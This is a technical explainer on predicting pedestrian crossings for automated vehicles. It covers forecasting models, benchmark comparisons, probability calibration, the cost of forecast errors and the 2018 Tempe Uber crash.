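| 3 s | 0.2 s | Under 1% | 3.4 s | 31% |
| 4 s | Car has passed | – | 7.1 s | 99% |

At first, braking only keeps the time gap from shrinking, because the car is still getting closer. The gap becomes inviting only when the car has almost stopped. Both forecasts use the same pedestrian and the same past, but one predicts waiting and the other crossing. This creates a loop in which the forecast changes the car's speed, the speed changes the pedestrian's choice, and that choice determines whether the forecast was right.

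A forecaster trained on human-driven cars learns how pedestrians behave on average across those drivers' responses. Suppose drivers brake for 60% of the pedestrians at a particular crossing. Of these pedestrians, 90% cross before the car, compared with 10% of the others. The forecaster learns that 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 58% cross first. The right figure may be closer to 90% for an automated car that always brakes there, and closer to 10% for one that never does.

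A forecast conditioned on the car's plan avoids this averaging. The planner sends the forecaster each plan it is considering, such as "keep going" or "brake gently", and the forecaster returns the pedestrian's likely path for each. The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) describes a step in this direction from 2016, which added a second switching model for whether the ego vehicle was driving or braking. *Off The Beaten Sidewalk* (2020) explicitly models the pedestrian's side of the exchange in spaces shared with cars. The modelled pedestrian picks one vehicle to attend to and then decides whether to yield to it. The chance of yielding depends on how close the two would come and how soon. A pedestrian who yields slows down and then stops near the vehicle's path, a pattern the model learned from recordings.

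Recordings can mislead a conditioned forecaster, because drivers often brake when a pedestrian has already begun to move. In the example, some of the 90% would have crossed anyway, and their movement caused the braking. A network may treat their crossing as an effect of the braking and so overestimate that effect. The opposite error is more dangerous. If people in the recordings usually waited when the driver kept going, a planner might treat not slowing down as a way to make anyone wait. Someone who has not seen the car cannot yield to it, so the forecaster needs something like Kooij and colleagues' awareness condition.

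Driverless cars may drive differently from the cars in the recordings, and they have nobody at the wheel. The missing driver may matter less. AlAdawy and colleagues describe a street study in which most pedestrians managed to cross in front of a seemingly driverless car, although 80% of those interviewed had noticed the empty seat. In another study, many people said they would not cross in front of such a car. Onkhar and colleagues summarise two experiments, with 24 and 65 people, that measured when pedestrians decided or started to cross. Neither found a significant difference between attentive drivers and drivers distracted by, for instance, a newspaper, though people in the larger experiment felt safer when the driver made eye contact. Samples of this size could easily miss a modest effect. If the car's motion is the main cue, a forecaster trained on human drivers is most likely to work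 for a driverless car that brakes as early and as firmly as they did.

### Game theory and psychology

Game theory describes the encounter as two linked choices, with a cost for each outcome. The costs below are assumed, in arbitrary units, with the pedestrian's cost first:

| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | 0 / 2 | 100 / 100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 3 / 3 | 2 / 0 |

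Two outcomes are stable, meaning neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian goes and the car gives way, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. The payoffs do not determine which will happen. Slowing down, stepping forward or waving can settle it by showing one side what the other has chosen.

With the same costs, going is better than waiting only when the probability q that the car will give way is above 97%, since going costs 100 · (1 − q) on average and waiting costs 2 + q. Early, visible braking can raise q to that level. For a car with a reputation for always giving way, q would start above that level, so people would step out in front of it more readily than they do in any recording of human drivers.

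This calculation assumes that people know how bad each outcome would be and weigh the outcomes correctly. Psychological models describe how the decision develops over time. In one common type, a person gathers evidence that crossing is safe and sets off when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the evidence grows only while the gap is longer than 3.5 seconds. In front of the braking car in the table, it would start to grow just after the third second, and the person would set off some time later. A path forecast needs this starting time, which the calculation above cannot provide. A modeller has to estimate the threshold from data, and it probably differs between people and between cities.

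### Attention and interaction in the networks of 2026

Recent crossing predictors give attention and interaction their own inputs, and their ablations show how much each one contributes. Ashayer and colleagues divide the inputs from the PSI recordings into four streams. The attention stream covers gaze, head direction and hesitation, while the position stream covers distances to the kerb and the vehicle. The situation stream covers traffic, including vehicle speed. The interaction stream multiplies pairs of the other features, for example "hesitating" and "vehicle slows". They removed one stream at a time:

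| Inputs | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All four streams | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Without attention | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Without position | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Without situation | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Without interaction | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The result seems to confirm that traffic matters more than the pedestrian's gaze, but the situation stream also contains a numerical summary of the annotators' written explanations, so the ablation cannot show whether losing the traffic data or losing the text caused the drop. The interaction stream was redundant, probably because the network's attention layers can already combine the other streams. Its redundancy does not mean that the exchange between pedestrian and car is unimportant.

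*ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the choices of everyone in the scene together by minimising an energy, which is the total penalty for implausible answers. Each person has one score based on their appearance and movement, and another for how far the surroundings favour crossing. Each linked pair of people has a third score, estimating whether they will make the same choice. The penalty is −ln of an answer's probability, so unlikely answers receive a high penalty.

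In one example from PIE, a lone pedestrian's own score for crossing was 0.36, and the score from the surroundings was 0.22. With the paper's weights for PIE (2.5 and 1.2) and its extra penalty of 0.3 for contradicting the surroundings, the energies are

crossing: 2.5 · 1.02 + 1.2 · 1.51 + 0.3 = 4.7

not crossing: 2.5 · 0.45 + 1.2 · 0.25 = 1.4

The program chooses the option with the lower energy and correctly predicts that the person will not cross. If the person's own score had been 0.55, that score alone would have favoured crossing, but the program would still have predicted not crossing because the surroundings would have brought the energies to 3.6 for crossing and 2.3 for not crossing.

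The table gives the AUC of the full network, of versions without one of the three scores, and of PedCMT, a 2024 network that receives only bounding boxes and the car's speed:

| Network | JAAD, people with behaviour labels | JAAD, everyone | PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIA | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Without the person's own score | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Without the scores for pairs | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
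| Without the surroundings | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| PedCMT | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

Every part of ESIA contributes, but it outperforms the simpler network only on JAAD. On PIE, boxes and speed were enough to match it. On the JAAD pedestrians with behaviour labels, ESIA's F1 of 0.79 is only slightly above the roughly 0.77 that always predicting "crosses" would score. This baseline is inferred from the accuracy, precision and recall of the networks in the paper's comparison.

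Wu and colleagues want explanations such as "the pedestrian intends to cross because the vehicle is slowing", but their network cannot yet produce one. It merges the car's speed and the whole camera picture into a single score for the surroundings, so a low score might reflect a fast car, a red light or the shape of the road. The ablation removes all of these at once. A more informative test would remove only the car's speed. It would also report separately the cases in which the driver slowed before the pedestrian had moved, because the slowing could not then have been a reaction to the pedestrian's first step.

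## Forecasting several possible paths and the chance of crossing

A person at the kerb may wait or cross, and a car has to prepare for both. A model that forecasts a single path can represent only one of these outcomes or a blend of the two.

### Why the average path is wrong

In the earlier kerb example, suppose that 30% of people who look the same wait a second and then cross, while 70% stay. A network that trains on squared error does best by returning, at each moment, the position x that minimises

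0.3 · (d − x)² + 0.7 · x²

where d is how far into the road a crosser would be. The answer is x = 0.3 · d:

| Distance into the road, in metres | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses (30%) | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Stays (70%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best single forecast | 0 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.26 |

The forecast shows a pedestrian entering the lane at 0.42 m/s, though nobody does this. After four seconds, the people who cross have already left the 3.5 m wide lane and everyone else is on the pavement, so the car would be braking for an empty spot.

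Training on plain distance stops the network from blending the two paths, but its forecast then leaves out the crossing. If 30% of similar pedestrians cross, the expected distance, 0.3 · (d − x) + 0.7 · x, is smallest at x = 0. The network therefore forecasts "stays" for all of them unless more than half cross.

### Sampling a hidden variable

A conditional variational autoencoder gives the network an extra input z, a short list of random numbers that stands for whatever the past does not reveal, such as the decision to go. Ghiya and colleagues describe how SGNet uses one. During training, a recognition network sees both the past and the true future and returns a distribution q for z. Another network sees only the past and returns a distribution p. A decoder then turns the past and a value of z drawn from q into a path. On the road the future is unknown, so the program draws z from p instead,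 and several draws give several paths. The usual loss is

L = |ŷ − y|² + KL(q ‖ p)

where y is the true path, ŷ the forecast path and KL a measure of how far q departs from p. Without the KL term, the decoder would train on values of z that it seldom receives in use.

The same KL term can make all the paths nearly identical. Suppose p is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the recognition network places crossers around z = 1 and everyone else around z = −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The KL term is then ln 2 + (0.25 + 1)/2 − 0.5 = 0.82. The decoder can use z to separate crossers from everyone else, which removes the squared error of the average path, 1.44 m² in the example. This reduction is larger than the KL term, so using z lowers the total loss. If only 5% of people cross, the reduction falls to 0.33 m² and this encoding raises the total loss. The network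 might find an encoding with a smaller KL term, but the rarer crossing is, the less using z reduces the error. A network that ignores z returns the average path on every draw. Developers often give the KL term a smaller weight early in training to prevent this.

Sampling can also miss a rare path by chance. If a forecaster correctly gives crossing a 5% probability, twenty sampled paths will include no crossing 36% of the time, and six will include none 74% of the time.

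Many forecasting models therefore use a best-of-k training loss, which scores only the sampled path closest to the true one. The network can then predict one path that crosses the road and another that stays at the kerb without being penalised for the wrong one. But this loss, like minADE, ignores probability, so the share of sampled paths that enter the road is not the chance that the pedestrian will enter it.

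### Estimating goals step by step

At each observed frame, SGNet estimates a rough goal for every future moment. Attention weights these goals by how useful they seem, and the result goes into the encoder with the next frame and into the decoder as it builds the path. The weighting matters because a bad goal could otherwise mislead every later step. SGNet's loss has three parts:

L = minₖ D(ŷₖ, y) + D(g, y) + KL(q ‖ p)

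Here D is a root-mean-square distance, ŷₖ is the k-th candidate path and g is the set of goals. The middle term trains the goals directly against the true path.

In Ghiya and colleagues' design, the goals come from the encoder, not from the sampled z. All candidate paths therefore share one set of goals, and a distance-based loss pulls those goals towards the more common outcome. For most people at the kerb, the goals will lie at the kerb, so to predict a crossing, the decoder has to use z to overcome their influence.

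### Choosing targets, then paths

TNT (target-driven trajectory prediction), the comparison network in Waymo's keypoint study, replaces random draws with a list of places:

1. It gives a probability to each candidate end point, which for a pedestrian is a point on a grid around them, and estimates a small correction to its position.
2. It forecasts one path to each of the likeliest end points.
3. It scores the complete paths and keeps a few.

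The loss adds one part for each step:

L_target = −ln π(u) + H(offset error)

L_path = Σ H(ŷ(t) − y(t))

L_score = −Σ ψₖ · ln φₖ

In these formulas, π(u) is the probability of the grid point u nearest the true end, and H is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The network's score for path k is φₖ, and ψₖ is a target score that is higher for paths closer to the truth. During training, the second step predicts a path to the true end point, so the network does not average over destinations. The end-point step also keeps crossing and staying separate. If 30% of pedestrians cross, the average loss −0.3 · ln π(cross) − 0.7 · ln π(stay) is smallest when π(cross) = 0.3 and π(stay) = 0.7.

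Near-identical paths can again leave no room for a crossing. Suppose six neighbouring grid points at the kerb have a probability of 15% each and one point across the road has 10%. If the program keeps only the six most likely paths, the pedestrian waits in all of them and the crossing is lost. TNT avoids this by discarding paths that nearly duplicate a more likely one, but this can distort the probability of crossing. In this example, rescaling the remaining 15% and 10% gives 60% for waiting and 40% for crossing. Before rescaling, the program should add the probabilities of the discarded paths to the one it keeps, which gives 90% and 10%.

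### Crossing prediction as a partner

Adding the probabilities of all paths that enter the road in front of the car gives a chance of crossing. A network can also predict that chance through a separate output, trained by minimizing the negative log-likelihood. Training on both tasks can improve each, although in Waymo's study it improved the path forecast only when the network was given keypoints. If the paths imply a 40% chance of crossing but the separate output gives 70%, the planner needs a rule for choosing between them, and a wide gap is a reason for caution.

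Another option is to use one forecast as an input to the other. Yao and colleagues' network predicts a person's future actions, such as walking or standing, and uses them to infer the person's present intention. *TrajFusionNet+* uses forecast paths in a similar way. A transformer forecasts the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed for the next two seconds. A second transformer takes these forecasts and the observed values as input, and another branch of the network takes the camera image with the forecast boxes drawn on it. One advantage is that path forecasting needs no crossing labels, so more training data is available. PIE yielded 49,527 sequences for path forecasting and only 4,770 for crossing prediction.

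Removing the forecast path from the second transformer lowered AUC on PIE from 0.91 to 0.89 and F1 from 0.87 to 0.84. It made little difference on JAAD with all visible people, where removing the drawn boxes had a larger effect, lowering AUC from 0.86 to 0.80. These boxes show both the observed path and the forecast, so the drop does not show how much the forecast alone contributes.

TrajFusionNet+ trains its path forecaster on squared error, so for an undecided pedestrian it passes on the average of the possible paths. This does less harm here than it would in a planner. In the kerb example, the average path covers 30% of the distance a crossing pedestrian would travel, so it predicts position poorly but is still a usable measure of the chance of crossing.

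### One benchmark, several versions

Early crossing predictors used different samples and procedures, which made progress hard to measure. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) proposed common rules for JAAD and PIE and used them to rank existing methods. Under these rules, a network receives 16 frames, about half a second of video, ending one to two seconds before the event. The paper also introduced PCPA, which uses attention to combine posture, bounding boxes, the car's speed and image crops.

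For a pedestrian who crosses, the event is the start of the crossing. For one who doesn't, it is the last frame in which the person is visible, according to *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025). Many of the people who don't cross leave the frame because the car is passing them, so a network may get some of its accuracy by recognising people who are about to leave the frame.

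Later papers cite the same benchmark but do not all follow the same rules. The table compares their tests on PIE, which has six numbered sets of recordings. MFT is the network of Li, Zhong and Müller, and *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* presents ADAPT. The other two entries come from *GTransPDM* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and *STC-MGNet* (Li and Wang, 2026).

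| Network | Window | Training / validation / test | Warning time | Posture | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajFusionNet+ | 0.5 s | Benchmark's split | 1–2 s | None | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| GTransPDM | 0.5 s | Sets 1, 2, 4 / 5, 6 / 3 | 1–2 s | Keypoints | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| GTransPDM without posture | 0.5 s | Sets 1, 2, 4 / 5, 6 / 3 | 1–2 s | None | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| MFT | 0.5 s | Sets 1, 2, 6 / 4, 5 / 3 | 1–2 s | Labels for behaviour | 0.89 | 0.82 |
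| ADAPT | 0.5 s | Sets 1, 2, 6 / 4, 5 / 3 | 1–2 s | Keypoints | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| STC-MGNet | 1 s | 50% / 10% / 40% | Not stated | Keypoints | 0.88 | 0.78 |

TrajFusionNet+ and GTransPDM are reasonably comparable. MFT and ADAPT use the same test recordings but different training data. STC-MGNet is not comparable with the rest, because it receives twice as much video and its window might end closer to the crossing, which would make the task easier. It is also unclear when the window ends for the JAAD results in Li and Müller (2025), in *ACIT*, because they describe a forecast one to two seconds ahead but also place the final frame immediately before the event.

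Even where the evaluation rules match, small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another. MFT's AUC on PIE had a standard deviation of 0.031 over five training runs, while the AUCs in the whole table span only 0.04. Published scores for the same baseline also vary between papers. PCPA's AUC on the full JAAD dataset is 0.77 in the TrajFusionNet+ paper, 0.79 in the ADAPT paper and 0.86 in the GTransPDM paper.

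Scores also fall when one network is trained on two datasets. TrajFusionNet+ trained on PIE and JAAD together, without the car's speed, reached an AUC of 0.84 on PIE and 0.78 on JAAD. Compared with separately trained networks that used speed, leaving out speed accounts for most of the loss on PIE but none of the loss on JAAD. The separately trained networks without speed scored 0.86 on both datasets.

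### Does posture help to predict crossings?

Xie and colleagues ran the most useful test, training the same network with and without keypoints:

| Test | AUC without posture | With posture | F1 without posture | With posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, benchmark split | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| PIE, random split by person | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| JAAD, everyone | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

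They trust the random split more because the benchmark takes its samples from long continuous recordings. But a random split puts people from the same drive into both training and test data, whereas a car in use is always on a new drive. The benchmark split is closer to real use, and posture made the predictions worse on it. The clear gain on JAAD may be partly because that dataset has no measured speeds. It records the car's motion only in categories such as stopped or moving fast, so the other cues are less informative and posture can add more. SGNetPose+ showed the same pattern for paths.

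(The TrajFusionNet+ paper's comparison lists GTransPDM's PIE result without posture beside its JAAD result with posture, as if they came from one network.)

Li and Wang started from posture and added other inputs, so their study measures what those inputs add, not how much posture contributes. For the JAAD pedestrians with behaviour labels, posture alone gave an accuracy of 0.62 and the full network reached 0.70. Always predicting "crosses" would score about 0.63, calculated from the published precision and recall. On PIE, adding the image and the car's speed raised F1 from 0.60 to 0.78 but left AUC almost unchanged (0.89 and 0.88). The network therefore ranked pedestrians no better with the extra inputs, but it scored more of the crossers above the threshold. Lowering the threshold might have achieved much of this with posture alone.

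MFT's inputs include labels for gaze, gestures, walking and direction. Removing them cut accuracy from 0.74 to 0.68 for the pedestrians in JAAD who have behaviour labels. On PIE, removing them cut accuracy from 0.90 to 0.88 but raised AUC from 0.89 to 0.93. Human annotators supplied these labels, so a car that has to estimate them from video would probably gain less from them.

Estimating posture also takes time. In the TrajFusionNet+ paper's measurements on a consumer graphics card, PCPA took 15.5 milliseconds by itself and 239 milliseconds with pose estimation for all 16 frames. A car could store earlier keypoints and estimate the pose only in the newest frame, which takes about 14 milliseconds. TrajFusionNet+ doesn't use posture but takes 197 milliseconds, mostly to segment four images of the scene. With a faster segmentation network, it takes 88 milliseconds.

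### Making the probabilities honest

Suppose a network gives each of ten pedestrians an 80% chance of crossing. If eight cross, its probabilities are calibrated for this group. If six cross, it appears overconfident, but ten cases are too few to be sure. Even if its probabilities were calibrated, six or fewer would cross about 12% of the time. A proper check needs hundreds of pedestrians, grouped by predicted probability.

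To correct the probabilities, a developer converts each one into a score s = ln(p/(1 − p)) and fits two numbers, a and b, on pedestrians that the network has not trained on:

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

With a = 0.29 and b = 0, 80% becomes 60% and 95% becomes 70%. This also raises 20% to 40%, which is wrong if the low probabilities were already accurate. The offset b corrects probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. As long as a is positive, the correction doesn't change how pedestrians are ranked by probability, so AUC stays the same. A model can therefore have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated.

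Many crossing predictors are biased in this way because, like TrajFusionNet+, MFT and ADAPT, they give the rarer outcome more weight in training. If 28% of people cross, as in PIE, and the weights fully balance the two groups, each crosser counts 2.6 times as much as a non-crosser. The network's odds of crossing, p/(1 − p), are then 2.6 times too high, so a person with a true chance of 28% is given a 50% chance. Dividing the odds by 2.6 corrects this for PIE and turns an output of 80% into 61%. On a street where only 5% of people cross, the same 80% output would correspond to a chance of about 17%, provided that crossers and non-crossers look as they do in PIE.

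### Widening a forecast to a chosen coverage

Conformal prediction takes any forecaster and adds a margin wide enough to contain the truth a chosen share of the time. To obtain 90% coverage three seconds ahead, a developer takes n pedestrians from outside the training data, measures the forecast error for each and sorts the errors. The margin is the error at position

⌈0.9 · (n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 pedestrians this is the 18th smallest error. If that is 1.9 m, the program draws a circle of 1.9 m around each new forecast, and a new pedestrian will be inside with a probability of at least 90%. This holds however poor the forecaster is, although a poor one gets a large circle. To cover the whole path at once, the developer sorts each person's largest error over the path, because separate 90% circles at four moments could all contain the same person as little as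 60% of the time.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new pedestrian could have been any member of the group used to set the margin. This assumption fails when the car drives in a new city, when the developer counts hundreds of overlapping samples of a few people as separate cases, or when the car's braking changes what pedestrians do.

Even when the assumption holds, coverage is an average over all pedestrians. In the earlier example, where five of 100 people at the kerb cross, a circle of radius zero around the forecast "stays" has 95% coverage but misses every crossing. Coverage of 99% requires a radius of 2.8 m at three seconds. That circle includes the crossers, but for every pedestrian it also covers much of the pavement and most of the lane.

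Setting the margin separately for each outcome is better. For crossing, the developer takes only people who did cross, sorts the crossing probabilities that the network gave them, and picks a threshold that at least 90% of new crossers will exceed. The program then keeps "crosses" as a possibility for anyone above that threshold. This method needs at least nine crossers, and many more for a stable threshold. It also causes false alarms among the people who stay, and a weak forecaster will produce many of them.

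### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and produce text. Their training data covers far more varied scenes than PIE or JAAD, so they might recognise an unusual situation that a specialised network would miss.

Vision-language models that were not trained on the task have had mixed results. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) tested Google's Gemini on the JAAD pedestrians who have behaviour labels, using short clips that ended one second before the event. Gemini's AUC was 0.76, higher than the 0.70 of MFT and STC-MGNet on pedestrians from the same group. Its accuracy was 0.73 and its precision 0.96. These figures imply that it missed about three in ten crossers and that nearly 80% of the samples were crossings, so always answering "crosses" would have been more accurate. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language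 Foundation Models*, found that adding the car's speed, changes in that speed and the time ahead to the prompt improved accuracy by up to 19.8%.

*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) tested vision language models on virtual-reality recordings. Before training on the task, the models did worse than a specialised network, and asking them to reason step by step did not help. After training, the best models beat the specialised network by 9% in accuracy. Gaze data also became more useful once the models had trained with it.

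Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, tested longer warning times. Their model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion adjustable weights, sees eight frames with the pedestrian in a red box. The question lists seven cues to check, including head direction, traffic lights, other people and the car's speed. The program reads the chance of crossing from the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no". TrEP, the comparison network, receives only boxes and the car's speed. These are the AUC values on PIE:

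| Method | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Vision-language model, all cues | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Both combined | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Vision-language model, car's speed as the only cue | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Vision-language model, no cues | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The large model did worse than TrEP at every warning time, and combining the two gained at most 0.02. Vinkestijn and You also chose how to mix them using half of the test samples, then scored the result on the other half, which came from the same drives.

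They argue that long-range prediction depends on signs of planning. Four seconds before the event, 73% of crossers in PIE had their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of those who did not cross, while movement towards the road differed much less (38% and 30%). Their model seems to make little use of head direction. Removing the head cue from the question left AUC at four seconds almost unchanged (0.79), and the car's speed alone did almost as well as all seven cues. Speed can reveal that the driver has already reacted. The pictures may also be too small, because the program shrinks each frame to 336 by 336 pixels. With the camera constant used earlier and original frames 1,080 pixels high, a person 39 m away would be about 14 pixels tall, and their head about two.

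On JAAD, which none of the methods had trained on, the vision-language model kept an AUC of 0.63 at four seconds, while TrEP's fell to 0.47. This is only weak evidence that the vision-language model transfers better, because the test had just 59 samples, about 20 of them crossings. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.63 runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.78.

Delay is a further obstacle. The eight frames and the question come to about 1,500 units of input, which require some 100 trillion calculations in a model of this size. A data-centre processor of the kind Vinkestijn and You used would need an estimated quarter of a second or so per pedestrian, compared with ADAPT's published time of 17 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 3.5 m in a quarter of a second. A smaller model with 8 billion weights came within 0.02 of the combined method's F1 at two to four seconds, so the larger model may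 be much bigger than necessary. A car could also use such a model only for pedestrians about whom a faster network's forecast is uncertain.

### When the whole driving system trains together

In an end-to-end driving system, everything between the sensors and the car's own path is trained together. The pedestrian forecast may remain a separate stage. UniAD, a research system from 2023, tracks road users and forecasts their paths, then passes both the results and its internal numbers to the planner. Waymo's EMMA, from 2024, uses a large multimodal model that takes in camera images and writes the car's future positions as text, so it can plan a path past a pedestrian without outputting a forecast of where that pedestrian will be.

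Joint training changes what a forecast means. If the loss is

L = L_plan + λ · L_forecast

then λ sets how much the forecast's accuracy counts. With a large λ, the forecast stays close to what people do. With a small one, the network may learn to place a waiting pedestrian in the lane because this makes the planner slow down as human drivers did in the recordings. The driving may improve while the forecast becomes false, and a 30% chance of crossing no longer means that three in ten such people cross.

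If a driving network plans without an explicit forecast, engineers have no predicted probabilities to calibrate and no predicted paths to draw a conformal margin around. They can still train an extra output to read pedestrians' future paths from the network's internal activations, which shows what information is present but not whether the planner used it. An independent forecaster that runs alongside the network and can trigger braking provides a probability that people can check, but it will sometimes disagree with the planner and be wrong.

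## How forecast errors lead to collisions or needless braking

The planner may brake late or not at all if the forecaster fails to predict a crossing, and it brakes unnecessarily if the forecaster predicts one that doesn't happen. The harm from either mistake depends on the car's speed, the traffic behind it and how early the planner has to decide.

### A crossing recognised half a second late

At 50 km/h, a car that brakes hard (6 m/s²) after a delay of half a second can just stop in 23 m. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the lane exactly that far ahead, and the forecaster recognises the crossing t seconds too late. The car covers v·t metres at full speed in the meantime, and those metres are missing at the end of its stop. Its speed when it reaches the pedestrian is therefore

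v_impact = √(2·a·v·t)

With t = 0.5 s, this is √(2 · 6 · 13.9 · 0.5) = 9.1 m/s, or 33 km/h.

| Recognised too late by | Speed at the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 km/h |
| 0.1 s | 15 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 21 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 33 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 46 km/h |
| 1.2 s or more | 50 km/h |

Impact speed rises with the square root of the braking delay, so the first tenths of a second add the most. The pedestrian is also unlikely to get clear in time, because a car that starts braking half a second late arrives only 0.14 seconds later than one that doesn't brake at all, and a walker covers 19 cm in that time.

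The same calculation shows how useful an early cue could be. In Kalantarov and colleagues' laboratory, pedestrians' heads and shoulders started moving forward 0.86 seconds before the foot lifted. A forecaster that could detect this reliably from a moving car would more than make up the half second.

### Braking for someone who stays

If a car wrongly expects a pedestrian to leave the kerb and brakes at 6 m/s², the car behind may hit it. A driver following one second behind at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, runs into the first car at a speed difference of 32 km/h. If the first car had braked at 3 m/s² and the second still at 6 m/s², the two would never have come closer than 7 m.

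A false alarm in a forecast several seconds ahead is less dangerous than one at the last moment, so the Bosch team accepts more false alarms in forecasts that look further ahead. Even at the team's 2.5% limit for forecasts one second ahead, a car passing 200 people on a shopping street would raise five false alarms.

A false alarm that leads to gentle braking delays the car. A car that stops from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² and pulls away at 2 m/s² loses about six seconds, even if it sets off again at once. It may stay stopped longer if the forecaster keeps predicting that someone at a bus stop is about to cross. Drivers behind may then overtake, and the stopped car hides the pedestrian from them.

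### How likely must a crossing be?

Let p be the chance that the person steps in front of the car, C_brake the cost of braking for someone who stays, and C_hit the cost of failing to brake for someone who crosses. Braking then costs (1 − p)·C_brake on average, and driving on costs p·C_hit. Braking is the better choice when

p > C_brake / (C_brake + C_hit)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the braking threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At 100 to 1 the threshold is about 1%, and at 10,000 to 1 it is about 0.01%. The choice of ratio is a value judgement.

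With a threshold this low, tiny errors in probability can change whether the car brakes. If the true chance of crossing is 0.2% and the forecaster estimates 0.05%, the car drives on when it should brake. Checking such low probabilities takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a group's chance of crossing is below 0.1%, a developer would have to observe about 3,000 pedestrians from that group without seeing a single crossing.

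In the earlier example, 5 of 100 people at the kerb cross. To lower one person's chance of crossing from 5% to 0.1%, the car needs evidence that is about 50 times as likely for someone who stays as for someone who crosses. Posture provides much weaker evidence. In Vinkestijn and You's figures for PIE, a head turned away from the road four seconds before the event is only 2.3 times as likely among people who don't cross as among those who do, which would lower the chance from 5% to 2.2%.

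In this rule, p should be the chance that a person steps out when it is too late to stop, because the car can still brake for anyone who moves earlier. Counting those earlier crossings, as a literal reading of the rule does, would make the car stop for nearly everyone at the kerb. At 50 km/h, the car can't stop in time for someone who steps out in the last 1.7 seconds before it passes, but few people who have seen the car would step out then. The planner can also slow the car without stopping it. Driving 50 m at 40 km/h instead of 50 takes 0.9 seconds longer and shortens the stopping distance from 23 m to 16 m.

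Crowds make the problem harder because small chances add up. If 20 people stand at the kerb and each has an independent 0.02% chance of stepping out, the chance that at least one does is about 0.4%. A car that applies the 0.1% threshold to the whole scene will wait, even though none of the 20 reaches it alone. On a busy street, where new people keep arriving, the car might never proceed.

### Tempe, 2018

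On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact.

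| Time before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Travels along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between staying still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Travels along the next lane |
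| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software forecast each object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as standing still. The woman was walking steadily into the car's path, but the software alternately forecast her path as that of a stationary object and that of a vehicle moving parallel to the car.

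The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still forecast a crossing from a pedestrian's speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified the victim as one. A constant-velocity forecast from an unbroken track might have predicted the collision.

The car had time to act on such a forecast. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. With these limits and a half-second delay, the car needed about 2.6 seconds' warning to stop. It had already been tracking the pedestrian for three seconds when that much time remained before impact.

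A precaution against false alarms made the outcome worse. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was programmed to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could trigger extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software did not brake hard because it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits and was not designed to brake just to soften an impact. The car hit her at 63 km/h. If braking had reached 7 m/s² half a second after detection, the car would have hit her at about 50 km/h.

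The company had some reason to worry about being hit from behind. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed needless braking.

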